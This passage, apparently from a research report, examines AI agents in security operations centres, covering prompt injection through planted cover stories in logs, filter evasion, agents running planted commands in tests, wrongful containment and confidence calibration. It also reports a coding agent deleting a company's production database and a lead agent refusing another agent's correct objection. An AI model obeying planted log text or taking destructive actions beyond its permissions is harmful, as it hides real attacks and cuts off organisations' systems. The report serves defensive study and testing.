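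The average attack success rate across all tasks fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with the strongest one. These averages make both the model and the defence look stronger than they are, because they include two kinds of text that barely worked, which an attacker would avoid. For the most successful text in each task, the average fell from 68% to 30%.

The experiment tested only GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model that was small and cheap even then, so these rates are a poor guide to a product running on a strong model today. The ranking of the attacks may apply to newer models better than the rates do.

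### Instructions against cover stories

Canale tested much newer models in the simulated company described earlier and prompted them to treat every field as untrusted data, never as an instruction.

Fixed instructions, such as demands to classify the activity as harmless, did almost nothing. When Canale put them in every field the attacker could write to, Flash-Lite closed one attack because of the text and kept open three that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed none and called the cases with planted text malicious.

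Canale then gave the attacker a chance to adapt. A second model wrote text for the fields that the intruder controlled, saw only the resulting verdict, and tried again. These counts come from the published percentages:

| | Flash-Lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks examined | 46 | 28 |
| Closed with no planted text | 19 | 4 |
| Remaining attacks targeted | 27 | 24 |
| Closed after one attempt | 6 | 4 |
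| Closed after up to four attempts | 10 | 4 |
| Closed after up to eight attempts | 15 | not tried |

The successful texts gave malicious activity an innocent explanation. One kind gave a malicious program a name that suggested an approved debugging session. Another made a command look like a routine health check, and a third cited a maintenance ticket to justify emergency access.

Gemini 4 looks harder to fool than Flash-Lite, but the samples are too small to be sure. It closed 4 of 24 targeted attacks, which is compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 37%. The gap between the two models after four attempts could also be chance, and reliably detecting a gap that size would take roughly 75 targeted attacks per model. Some of Gemini 4's four closures may not be due to the cover story, since it can give different verdicts on the same prompt. The models differed more clearly before anyone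 tried to deceive them, when Flash-Lite closed 41% of the attacks and Gemini 4 closed 14%.

The attacker in the experiment saw the verdicts, which a real intruder seldom does, so the results after one attempt are probably the better guide to an attack without feedback. But intruders can rehearse on a model of their own. Canale replayed the cover stories against a small model trained for triage, which had played no part in writing them. That model closed the attack in 36% to 40% of those prompts, compared with 28% without planted text. The attacker was also a small model, Flash-Lite itself, and a stronger one might well write better stories.

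A similar pattern appears in IT operations, where agents diagnose faults and propose repairs. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues caused errors in test applications so that the logs would record a false explanation and a harmful "fix", such as downgrading to software with a known flaw. The agents adopted the fix in 90% of 180 trials. Ten standard injection texts failed every time, even in the setup that was easiest to attack. The agents ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both now outdated. The researchers expect the attack to work on AI-run SOCs too, but they didn't test one.

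### Why labelling the text as data doesn't stop a lie

Telling a model to treat a field as data means that it shouldn't follow commands in the field, but a cover story may contain no commands. If the justification for emergency access mentions routine maintenance, a model can treat that sentence as data, exactly as instructed, and still count it as evidence that nothing is wrong.

The model can't simply disregard log text that an attacker could have written, because most alerts have harmless causes and honest engineers write the same sentences. How much a sentence should count depends on how often it accompanies attacks compared with harmless alerts. Suppose an alert has a 20% chance of being an attack, and a maintenance note accompanies 60% of harmless alerts but only 10% of attacks. Seeing the note should lower the chance of an attack to about 4%. Once attackers learn that the model reads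 these notes, they will write one every time. The note should then raise the chance from 20% to about 29%, because some honest engineers forget to write one.

A claim that an attacker can make without effort therefore deserves very little weight until something else confirms it. When the claim cites a ticket, the model could check whether the ticket exists, who opened it and whether it covers that machine. In the FIN-22 case, the model looked for the same task on every other laptop, which tested the claim that IT had installed an update. Canale's models had information on people's roles, working hours and on-call status but no ticket records, so they could not check a ticket number.

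Checking doesn't settle every case, since an intruder who has taken over an engineer's account may be able to open a genuine ticket. But it forces the attacker to control a second system, where the extra activity may set off another alert.

### Defences and their gaps

The simplest defence is to mark where each field begins and ends and warn the model not to trust the contents. When Pandey and Bhujang did this, false authority hid 15% of attacks from the classifier, down from 68%, but imitated structure still corrupted 75% of the summaries.

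Filters are meant to remove planted text before the model reads it. They work best on text that looks like an attack, but planted text in a log can look like routine operations. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) hid 32 harmful commands in realistic cloud logs, many of them presented as official repair steps. Microsoft's filter detected one and Google's detected none, although the filters caught the same commands when Shah removed the log formatting around them.

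The filter that Koutidis and colleagues tested caught nearly all of the hostile inputs. But those inputs came from published collections of jailbreak prompts, some with added disguises, so the test shows little about how well the filter catches cover stories. Attackers can also split their text across several log entries that each look innocent. This method defeats filters that examine one entry at a time, and Karanjai and colleagues succeeded with it 76.4% of the time.

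A more drastic option is to hide the attacker's words from the model. Pasquini and colleagues built a tool that first sends a marker word through every input it can find and records where the marker appears in the logs. In live use, it replaces the text in those places with a neutral label, such as "User#12", and always gives the same text the same label. The tool blocked every attack in their tests, though it can miss a field that nobody found during setup.

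Masking suits fault diagnosis, which seldom depends on what a visitor typed, but in a SOC the attacker's text is often the evidence. An attempted database attack may be visible only in the web address, and the model investigating FIN-22 had to decode the intruder's command to determine what it did. A SOC could still mask fields it rarely needs, such as browser names, and use ordinary detection rules to check some of the others.

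Restricting what the model may output doesn't stop it from reading the attacker's false claims before it chooses an answer. Pandey and Bhujang's strictest defence combined the field markings and the warning with a fixed set of permitted answers. Under this defence, false claims of authority hid 33% of attacks from the classifier, up from 15% with the markings and warning alone.

Limiting what a successful lie can achieve seems more promising. Canale's fixed limits on closing alerts reduced the attacker's successes after four attempts from ten to six against Flash-Lite, and from four to two against Gemini 4. In the complete system, the attacker tried to hide seven attacks and failed each time. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert twice, but each time another alert about the same attack stayed open, and the attacker couldn't write to it. With so few attacks, a true success rate as high as 35%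 would still produce no successes about one time in twenty.

This protection doesn't require anyone to spot the lie, but it is weaker against an attack that leaves only one trace.

Karanjai and colleagues combined filters, a hardened prompt and checks on the output. The combination stopped 90.4% of the attacks, but 8.4% of attempts still succeeded. An intruder can keep trying, and if each attempt independently had an 8.4% chance of success, at least one of eight would succeed about half the time. But repeated attempts also risk exposing the intruder. In Canale's experiment, more than 80% of the attempts led the model to call the activity malicious.

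A human reviewer may not recognise a planted explanation either. Pasquini and colleagues noticed that their agents made the false explanation more convincing by adding true details, such as the exact version of the server software. In Microsoft's phishing trial, where no attacker had written the reasons, analysts still accepted nearly half of the wrong "harmless" verdicts.

### When the model can act

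If a model only advises, planted text can hide an attack or produce a bad recommendation. A model with tools can also carry out the attacker's request. Shah gave eight models the planted cloud logs and the ability to run commands, which the test software intercepted before they could do any harm. The table shows how often five of the models tried to run the planted command exactly as written, in 160 trials each:

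| Model | Allowed to fix problems | Told only to investigate and report |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |

Telling a model only to report helped a great deal, but a model may not follow that instruction, as happened with Llama, so withholding the tool is safer. The test didn't measure whether the reports recommended the planted command to a human reader, so the second column understates the risk to a SOC that acts on the model's advice.

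A model can recognise planted text and still be influenced by it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the text in 72% of trials and never ran the planted command, but it ran some other risky command in 19%. It ran no risky commands in 50 trials on ordinary logs. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes removed the obviously suspicious part of a command and ran the rest. Stronger models have since replaced all five models tested, and the agents in these trials could run any command, so the rates don't apply to a current containment agent with a short list of permitted actions.

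Such an agent still chooses its action and target. Koutidis and colleagues therefore treat making the system act against a healthy machine as a separate attacker goal. The agent becomes a confused deputy, and the organisation shuts down its own service. The attacker may want only the shutdown, for example at an online shop on its busiest day, or may use it to keep the analysts occupied while working somewhere else.

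Attackers may find it easier to provoke a shutdown than to hide an attack, because text that fails to make activity look harmless often leads a model to flag it as hostile. In Pasquini's tests of standard injection texts, the agents identified hostile activity in 54% of runs and proposed countermeasures. An outsider could send obviously hostile text from an address that many customers share and wait for the agent to block that address. This is an inference from failed attacks on other systems, as none of these experiments measured how often an attacker could make an agent contain a healthy machine.

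Older automation has the same weakness. If a system locks accounts after repeated failed logins, anyone can lock out a colleague by typing wrong passwords.

Fixed limits on containment reduce the damage when an attacker tricks the model into shutting down machines, but they don't help when an attacker tricks it into closing a real alert. Making the model less likely to accept reassuring notes in the logs makes it harder to trick into closing real alerts, but probably easier to trick into shutting down machines unnecessarily. A SOC that gives a model authority both to close alerts and to contain machines has to test it against both kinds of deception.

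### The flaw in Gemini Cloud Assist

There is at least one documented case in a commercial product, Google's Gemini Cloud Assist, though it is a general cloud assistant and not a dedicated SOC tool. It helps customers run their cloud systems and can explain log entries. The security company Tenable found that an outsider could plant instructions in a customer's logs just by sending the customer's service a specially written request (*Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, 2025; also reported by SecurityWeek).

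When somebody asked the assistant about the logs, the planted text could make it include a convincing link to a phishing page in its answer. Tenable also warned that an attacker might misuse other services connected to the assistant. The user wouldn't see the planted text without opening an extra panel of details.

Tenable reported the flaw on 19 December 2024, and Google said on 5 March 2025 that it had fixed it. The assistant no longer turns web addresses in log summaries into disguised links, so users can see where a link leads. However, the model can still read planted text, which could distort a summary even without a link. Tenable rated the flaw as medium risk and described a demonstration, not a criminal attack.

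The same route exists in other software. Kerkhofs (2026) found in *Log poisoning in AI agents* that OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, copied outsiders' text into its own logs without cleaning it. An outsider could insert nearly 15 kilobytes of text, enough for a detailed cover story.

### Testing against an attacker who adapts

The experiments so far either use outdated models or include too few attacks. A better test would take place in a working SOC, with current models and a team paid to deceive them. The team would stage each attack twice, once plainly and once with the best cover story it could devise, and run both versions several times, because a model can give different verdicts on the same evidence. An attack would count as hidden only if the SOC had an open alert about it in the plain version and none in the disguised version.

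The team should get only the feedback a real intruder would have, such as whether a stolen account still works, but should be free to practise on its own copy of the product. Some of the agents should be able to look up tickets and deployment records, because that is the most direct way to check a cover story and these experiments didn't test it. Analysts should judge the same alerts without a model, because people also believe plausible notes.

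In a second part of the test, the team would try to make the agent isolate healthy machines or block legitimate users, either on a replica of the network or with the final command intercepted. The testers would record how many actions the agent proposed, how many the fixed limits stopped, and how many people the remaining actions would have cut off. If the team could rarely hide an attack from an agent that checks its facts, and could rarely provoke an action that got past the limits, that would remove one of the best arguments for requiring a person's approval. If the team often succeeded, a high score on ordinary alerts would not justify letting the model close alerts or isolate machines alone.

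## Whether faster containment is worth the wrongful actions

An agent that contains attacks without approval will sometimes isolate a healthy machine, either by mistake or because an attacker provoked the action. But waiting for approval gives a real attack more time to do damage. A simple rule can be used to weigh these harms, though the numbers required are hard to get.

### When acting at once pays

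Let p be the chance that an alert is a real attack, L the loss avoided by acting now and not after review, and C the cost of a wrongful action. If the agent acts at once, the expected cost is (1 − p)C, because it does harm only when the activity was innocent. If it waits, the expected cost is pL. Acting at once is cheaper when pL > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

p > C/(C + L)

Chowdhury and Tanvir use the same formula to decide which alerts to escalate. Two invented cases show how far the threshold can move:

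| | Clerk's laptop | Order database |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrongful isolation (C) | $500 | $400,000 |
| Loss avoided by acting at once (L) | $20,000 | $600,000 |
| Act at once if p is above | 0.024 | 0.40 |
| Wrongful isolations worth accepting per attack stopped early (L/C) | 40 | 1.5 |

L is easy to overstate because it includes only the damage done during the wait, not the whole cost of the attack. If an analyst on duty can review the laptop alert in two minutes, L might be $1,000, and the threshold rises to a third. At two in the morning, with nobody reading alerts until eight, L could be far more than $20,000. So it can make sense to let an agent isolate a laptop at night but require approval for the same action during the day.

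The formula also assumes that the reviewer always decides correctly. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts accepted 54% of the planted false alarms. If reviewers approved wrongful containments at that rate, waiting for review would prevent only 46% of them. For the database, the cost attributable to acting at once would fall to $184,000, and the threshold would fall to about 0.23. If reviewers also refused some justified actions, the threshold would fall further.

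Even the laptop's threshold of 2.4% is far above the probability that an average alert comes from a successful attack, which was about one in 10,000 in Illinois. To reach that threshold, an investigation has to find evidence that is about 250 times as common in attacks as in harmless activity.

### Three response policies in a simulation

Canale compared three policies in the simulated company described earlier. Under the first, a person reviewed every alert, after a delay drawn from an assumed distribution. Under the second, the model isolated a target if it called the alert malicious with a confidence of at least 0.8, closed alerts it judged harmless, and sent the rest to a person. The third policy was also automatic but required a confidence of 0.95.

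The run was the one used for the triage test, in which the detectors found 39 of 73 attacks.

| | Person reviews every alert | Automatic | Automatic, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 | not reported |
| Median time to containment | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes | not reported |
| Reviews per day | 76 | 6 | not reported |
| Automatic actions per day | none | 16 | 14 |
| Wrongful automatic actions per day | none | 2 | 1.3 |

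Automatic handling was about 20 minutes faster, which matters when intruders take 29 minutes on average to spread. But it contained barely half as many attacks, because the model also closed alerts about real attacks, so nobody contained them. The difference of 15 attacks is consistent with the number that models discarded in the triage test.

None of the three policies let the model contain attacks while leaving every other alert to a person, so the experiment can't show that automatic containment stops fewer attacks than human review. It is better evidence against letting the model close alerts, which is a separate permission. If the model could only contain attacks, reviewers would still see the alerts it now closes. Together they would probably contain about as many attacks as reviewers alone, some of them sooner.

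Such a policy would save much less work, though. The published figures imply that the model closed about 54 alerts a day, if each automatic action dealt with one alert. Without automatic closing, people would have to review about 60 alerts a day, down from 76. Most of the saving in analysts' time came from closing alerts, but the faster response came from containment, so a team that wants only the faster response can allow automatic containment without automatic closing.

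The two medians also cover different sets of attacks. The 17 that the automatic policy contained may have been the more obvious ones, which a person might also have handled quickly.

About one automatic action in eight was wrongful. Canale's example is an engineer whom the system isolated during an incident, when a company can least spare one. The strict policy looks slightly better, but Canale scored only a day and a half of activity. The daily rates probably come from 3 wrongful actions out of 24 and 2 out of 21, a difference of one action.

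Whether two wrongful actions a day are acceptable depends on how often attacks occur, and they are far more frequent in this simulation than at a real company. Suppose every action isolates a laptop, with the costs given above. Two mistakes a day cost $1,000, so the agent has to stop an attack early every 20 days to break even. A company with one serious intrusion a year would lose $365,000 a year to wrongful isolations and save at most $20,000. It would break even at about 40 wrongful isolations a year.

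### The right attack but the wrong machine

For containment, p has to be the chance that the machine or account being contained is compromised, because a model can be right that an attack is under way and still act against the wrong target.

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) measured how often this happens. Four models each handled 40 simulated incidents in which an attacker sent a phishing email, stole passwords, moved to other machines and stole data. The models could search logs, isolate machines, block domains and reset accounts while the attack continued. Every incident included text planted to mislead the model.

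| Model | Incidents in which it contained anything | Incidents with a wrongful action | Actions preceded by a check of trusted evidence about the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% |

All four identified the real threat whenever they acted, but they also took other actions. Barnes considers Claude Sonnet 4.5 the most restrained because it investigated for about ten of the 15 steps before its first action, while GPT-5.2 acted at the fourth. But Sonnet's error rate is lower largely because it acted less often. Of the incidents in which it contained anything, 72% included a wrongful action, compared with 83% for GPT-5.2 and 70% for DeepSeek.

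These models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better. The prompt also listed every containment tool, which may have encouraged the models to use them. Barnes counted wrongful actions without estimating how much harm they would cause, and didn't test people on the same incidents. The last column is probably the most useful result, because it suggests that ordinary software could block containment until the agent has retrieved trusted evidence about that target.

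A second agent doesn't necessarily correct a mistaken containment. In a simulated incident in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), staff connected from outside through two VPN gateways, one of which was compromised. The lead agent contained the wrong one. Another agent identified the compromised gateway and objected, but the lead refused to change the target.

### Why a model's stated confidence isn't p

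A language model will state its confidence when asked, but the number may not reflect its accuracy. Canale's fine-tuned models gave 0.9 on every answer, because their training examples all contained that value. In one test of 345 alerts, the published rates imply that one of these models called 206 alerts harmless and was correct on about 76% of those. About 98% of the alerts it left open were attacks. A policy that required a minimum confidence would have accepted all of the model's verdicts or none of them, despite this difference in accuracy.

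*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model is perfectly calibrated if it gives the same confidence for every answer and that confidence equals its overall accuracy, even though this doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. A containment policy needs that separation to determine which actions to allow.

Models without this fine-tuning do vary their answers, but not always usefully. Canale scored their stated confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and stating 0.5 every time gives 0.25. Flash-Lite scored 0.25 and Gemini 4 scored 0.18. On tests unrelated to security alerts, *Beveridge* (2026) found that general models gave 23% to 67% of their answers the same top confidence, so no threshold could separate those answers.

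Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 and a DeepSeek model 99 trivia questions, and both usually stated higher confidence when they were right. But when the researchers reworded the confidence question, the stated confidence crossed a threshold of 0.8 for between 4% and 9% of the same answers, which in a SOC could decide whether an account stays open. Asking the model several times doesn't fully solve this, because all three repeat answers agreed with the original in 6 of the 17 cases where the original was wrong.

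A probability score that was accurate in testing can also be badly wrong in live use, where attacks are much rarer. In a test where half the alerts are attacks, 90% of the alerts the model scores at 0.9 may be real attacks. In a live queue with one attack in 10,000 alerts, the same evidence gives a probability of about 0.09%, well below even the laptop's threshold.

A team can estimate p better from its own records by counting how often the model was right about similar alerts at each level of stated confidence. Chowdhury and Tanvir likewise correct a detector's scores against known outcomes before applying the threshold. Canale recommends using the probability the model assigned internally to its verdict, adjusted on alerts kept out of training, instead of the number the model writes, but didn't test this. The correction has to use the organisation's own alerts. *Beveridge* describes models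 built to give reliable probabilities, and one of them was still overconfident on a subject outside its training.

How precise p must be depends on the action. Acting on the laptop is justified whether the true figure is 30% or 90%, because both are far above 2.4%. For the order database, a more precise estimate is needed, because acting is justified at 90% but not at 30%.

### The CrowdStrike outage

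The rule treats each wrongful action as a separate event, but one mistake can hit many machines at once. The best-known example is the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, which involved neither AI nor containment. CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to its endpoint security software, and Windows machines that received it crashed. Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million machines, fewer than 1% of those running Windows. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed procedures.

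CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. That protected machines that had not yet received it, but many others had already crashed, and staff had to repair those one at a time. The outage indicates how widely a containment agent's mistake could spread, because the agent relies on the same kind of software, with similar reach and privileges. If a vendor updates the model behind thousands of customers' agents and the new version misclassifies a common program, all of those agents could make the same mistake at about the same time.

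Rare events of this kind can account for most of the average cost. If one wrongful laptop isolation in 1,000 sets off a wider failure costing $2 million, the average cost of a wrongful isolation rises from $500 to about $2,500, and the threshold rises from 2.4% to 11%. A cap on isolations per hour removes much of that risk within one organisation, but it can't prevent the same error at thousands of others. Vendors can reduce that wider risk by sending a new model to a few customers first.

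Isolation should be easier to undo than a crash, although releasing a machine manually requires someone who can still log in. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports that Microsoft Defender's automatic isolation leaves the machine connected to Microsoft's security services, expires after a set time and lets staff release the machine at any point.

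### Public records of wrongful containment

*Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) shows how a company could lose that access. Enriquez set up a test network with 18 accounts and imitated an intruder using several of them, so that Defender would detect an attack with high confidence. Defender disabled all 18 accounts, including the domain administrator's. CSO Online reports that Microsoft declined to comment on the paper. Microsoft advises customers to leave the feature on and exclude particular users and devices where necessary.

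The test is good evidence that automatic containment needs a list of protected accounts, but it doesn't document a wrongful containment in a real organisation. There appears to be no well-documented public case of a language model wrongly isolating a machine or disabling an account in live use. The lack of public cases is weak reassurance, because companies have no reason to announce minor errors such as locking an employee out for ten minutes.

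Enriquez describes a phishing attack in spring 2025 in which Defender correctly disabled the victim's account and restricted logins on several machines. The analysts didn't realise that Defender had done this, so they took the restrictions for signs of a spreading attack and called in the security leadership. Even a justified action can therefore cause unnecessary alarm if analysts can't tell that the software took it.

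In April 2025, false alerts about leaked passwords locked many organisations' users out of their Microsoft accounts over a holiday weekend. *Microsoft leaked credentials false positives trigger widespread lockouts*, by the security vendor Field Effect, reports that an internal error in handling login tokens caused these wrongful lockouts. It does not attribute them to AI.

IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026) describes an outage caused by an AI agent that was writing software, not responding to an attack. The agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, and customers lost their reservation system for more than 30 hours. The agent's credentials allowed the deletion, and the interface it used also gave access to the backups. A containment agent with permission to wipe machines could do similar damage.

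Security vendors see many more automatic actions than the public does. Microsoft says it tests Defender's detectors before release without letting them act, and aims to keep false positives low. It has also reported that customers usually re-enable accounts that Defender disables. In one example, however, it found 44% still disabled two weeks later and concluded that nobody needed them. Neither observation gives an error rate, because victims of real attacks also get their accounts back.

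### Testing containment without closing

The most useful trial would test the policy that Canale left out, in which the agent could contain threats to ordinary laptops and staff accounts but could not close alerts, and people would review every alert. When the agent proposed a permitted action, software would choose at random whether to carry it out at once or wait for an analyst. For each proposal, the team would record whether the target was really compromised, how long the review took and what the user lost.

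Real attacks are too rare to provide an estimate of L, so a hired team would stage them without warning the analysts. L could then be estimated from how much further the team got when the agent had to wait. A few months of ordinary activity should be enough to estimate how often the common wrongful actions occur. One wrongful laptop isolation a month, at $500 each, would be worth accepting in an organisation that expects a serious intrusion at least every three years or so.

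The harm done by wrongful actions needs as much attention as the error rate. Vallabhaneni and colleagues report that security executives ask about the cost of false positives before they authorise an agent, but did not measure that cost. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) proposes requiring agents to justify each containment against its effect on the business, and to predict what would happen if they did nothing. That would help a reviewer spot bad reasoning, but a persuasive justification can still underestimate the damage, so somebody also has to ask the people who lost access how it affected them.

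A trial at one organisation is unlikely to include a mass error, in which a single mistake takes many machines offline, but such errors may cause most of the harm from wrongful actions. Estimating that risk would require records from many customers over several years, which vendors are best placed to collect. When a customer reverses an action, the vendor could ask whether a real incident had ended or the action was a mistake. Vendors could then publish the share of actions that were mistakes and the largest number of machines that any one mistake took offline.
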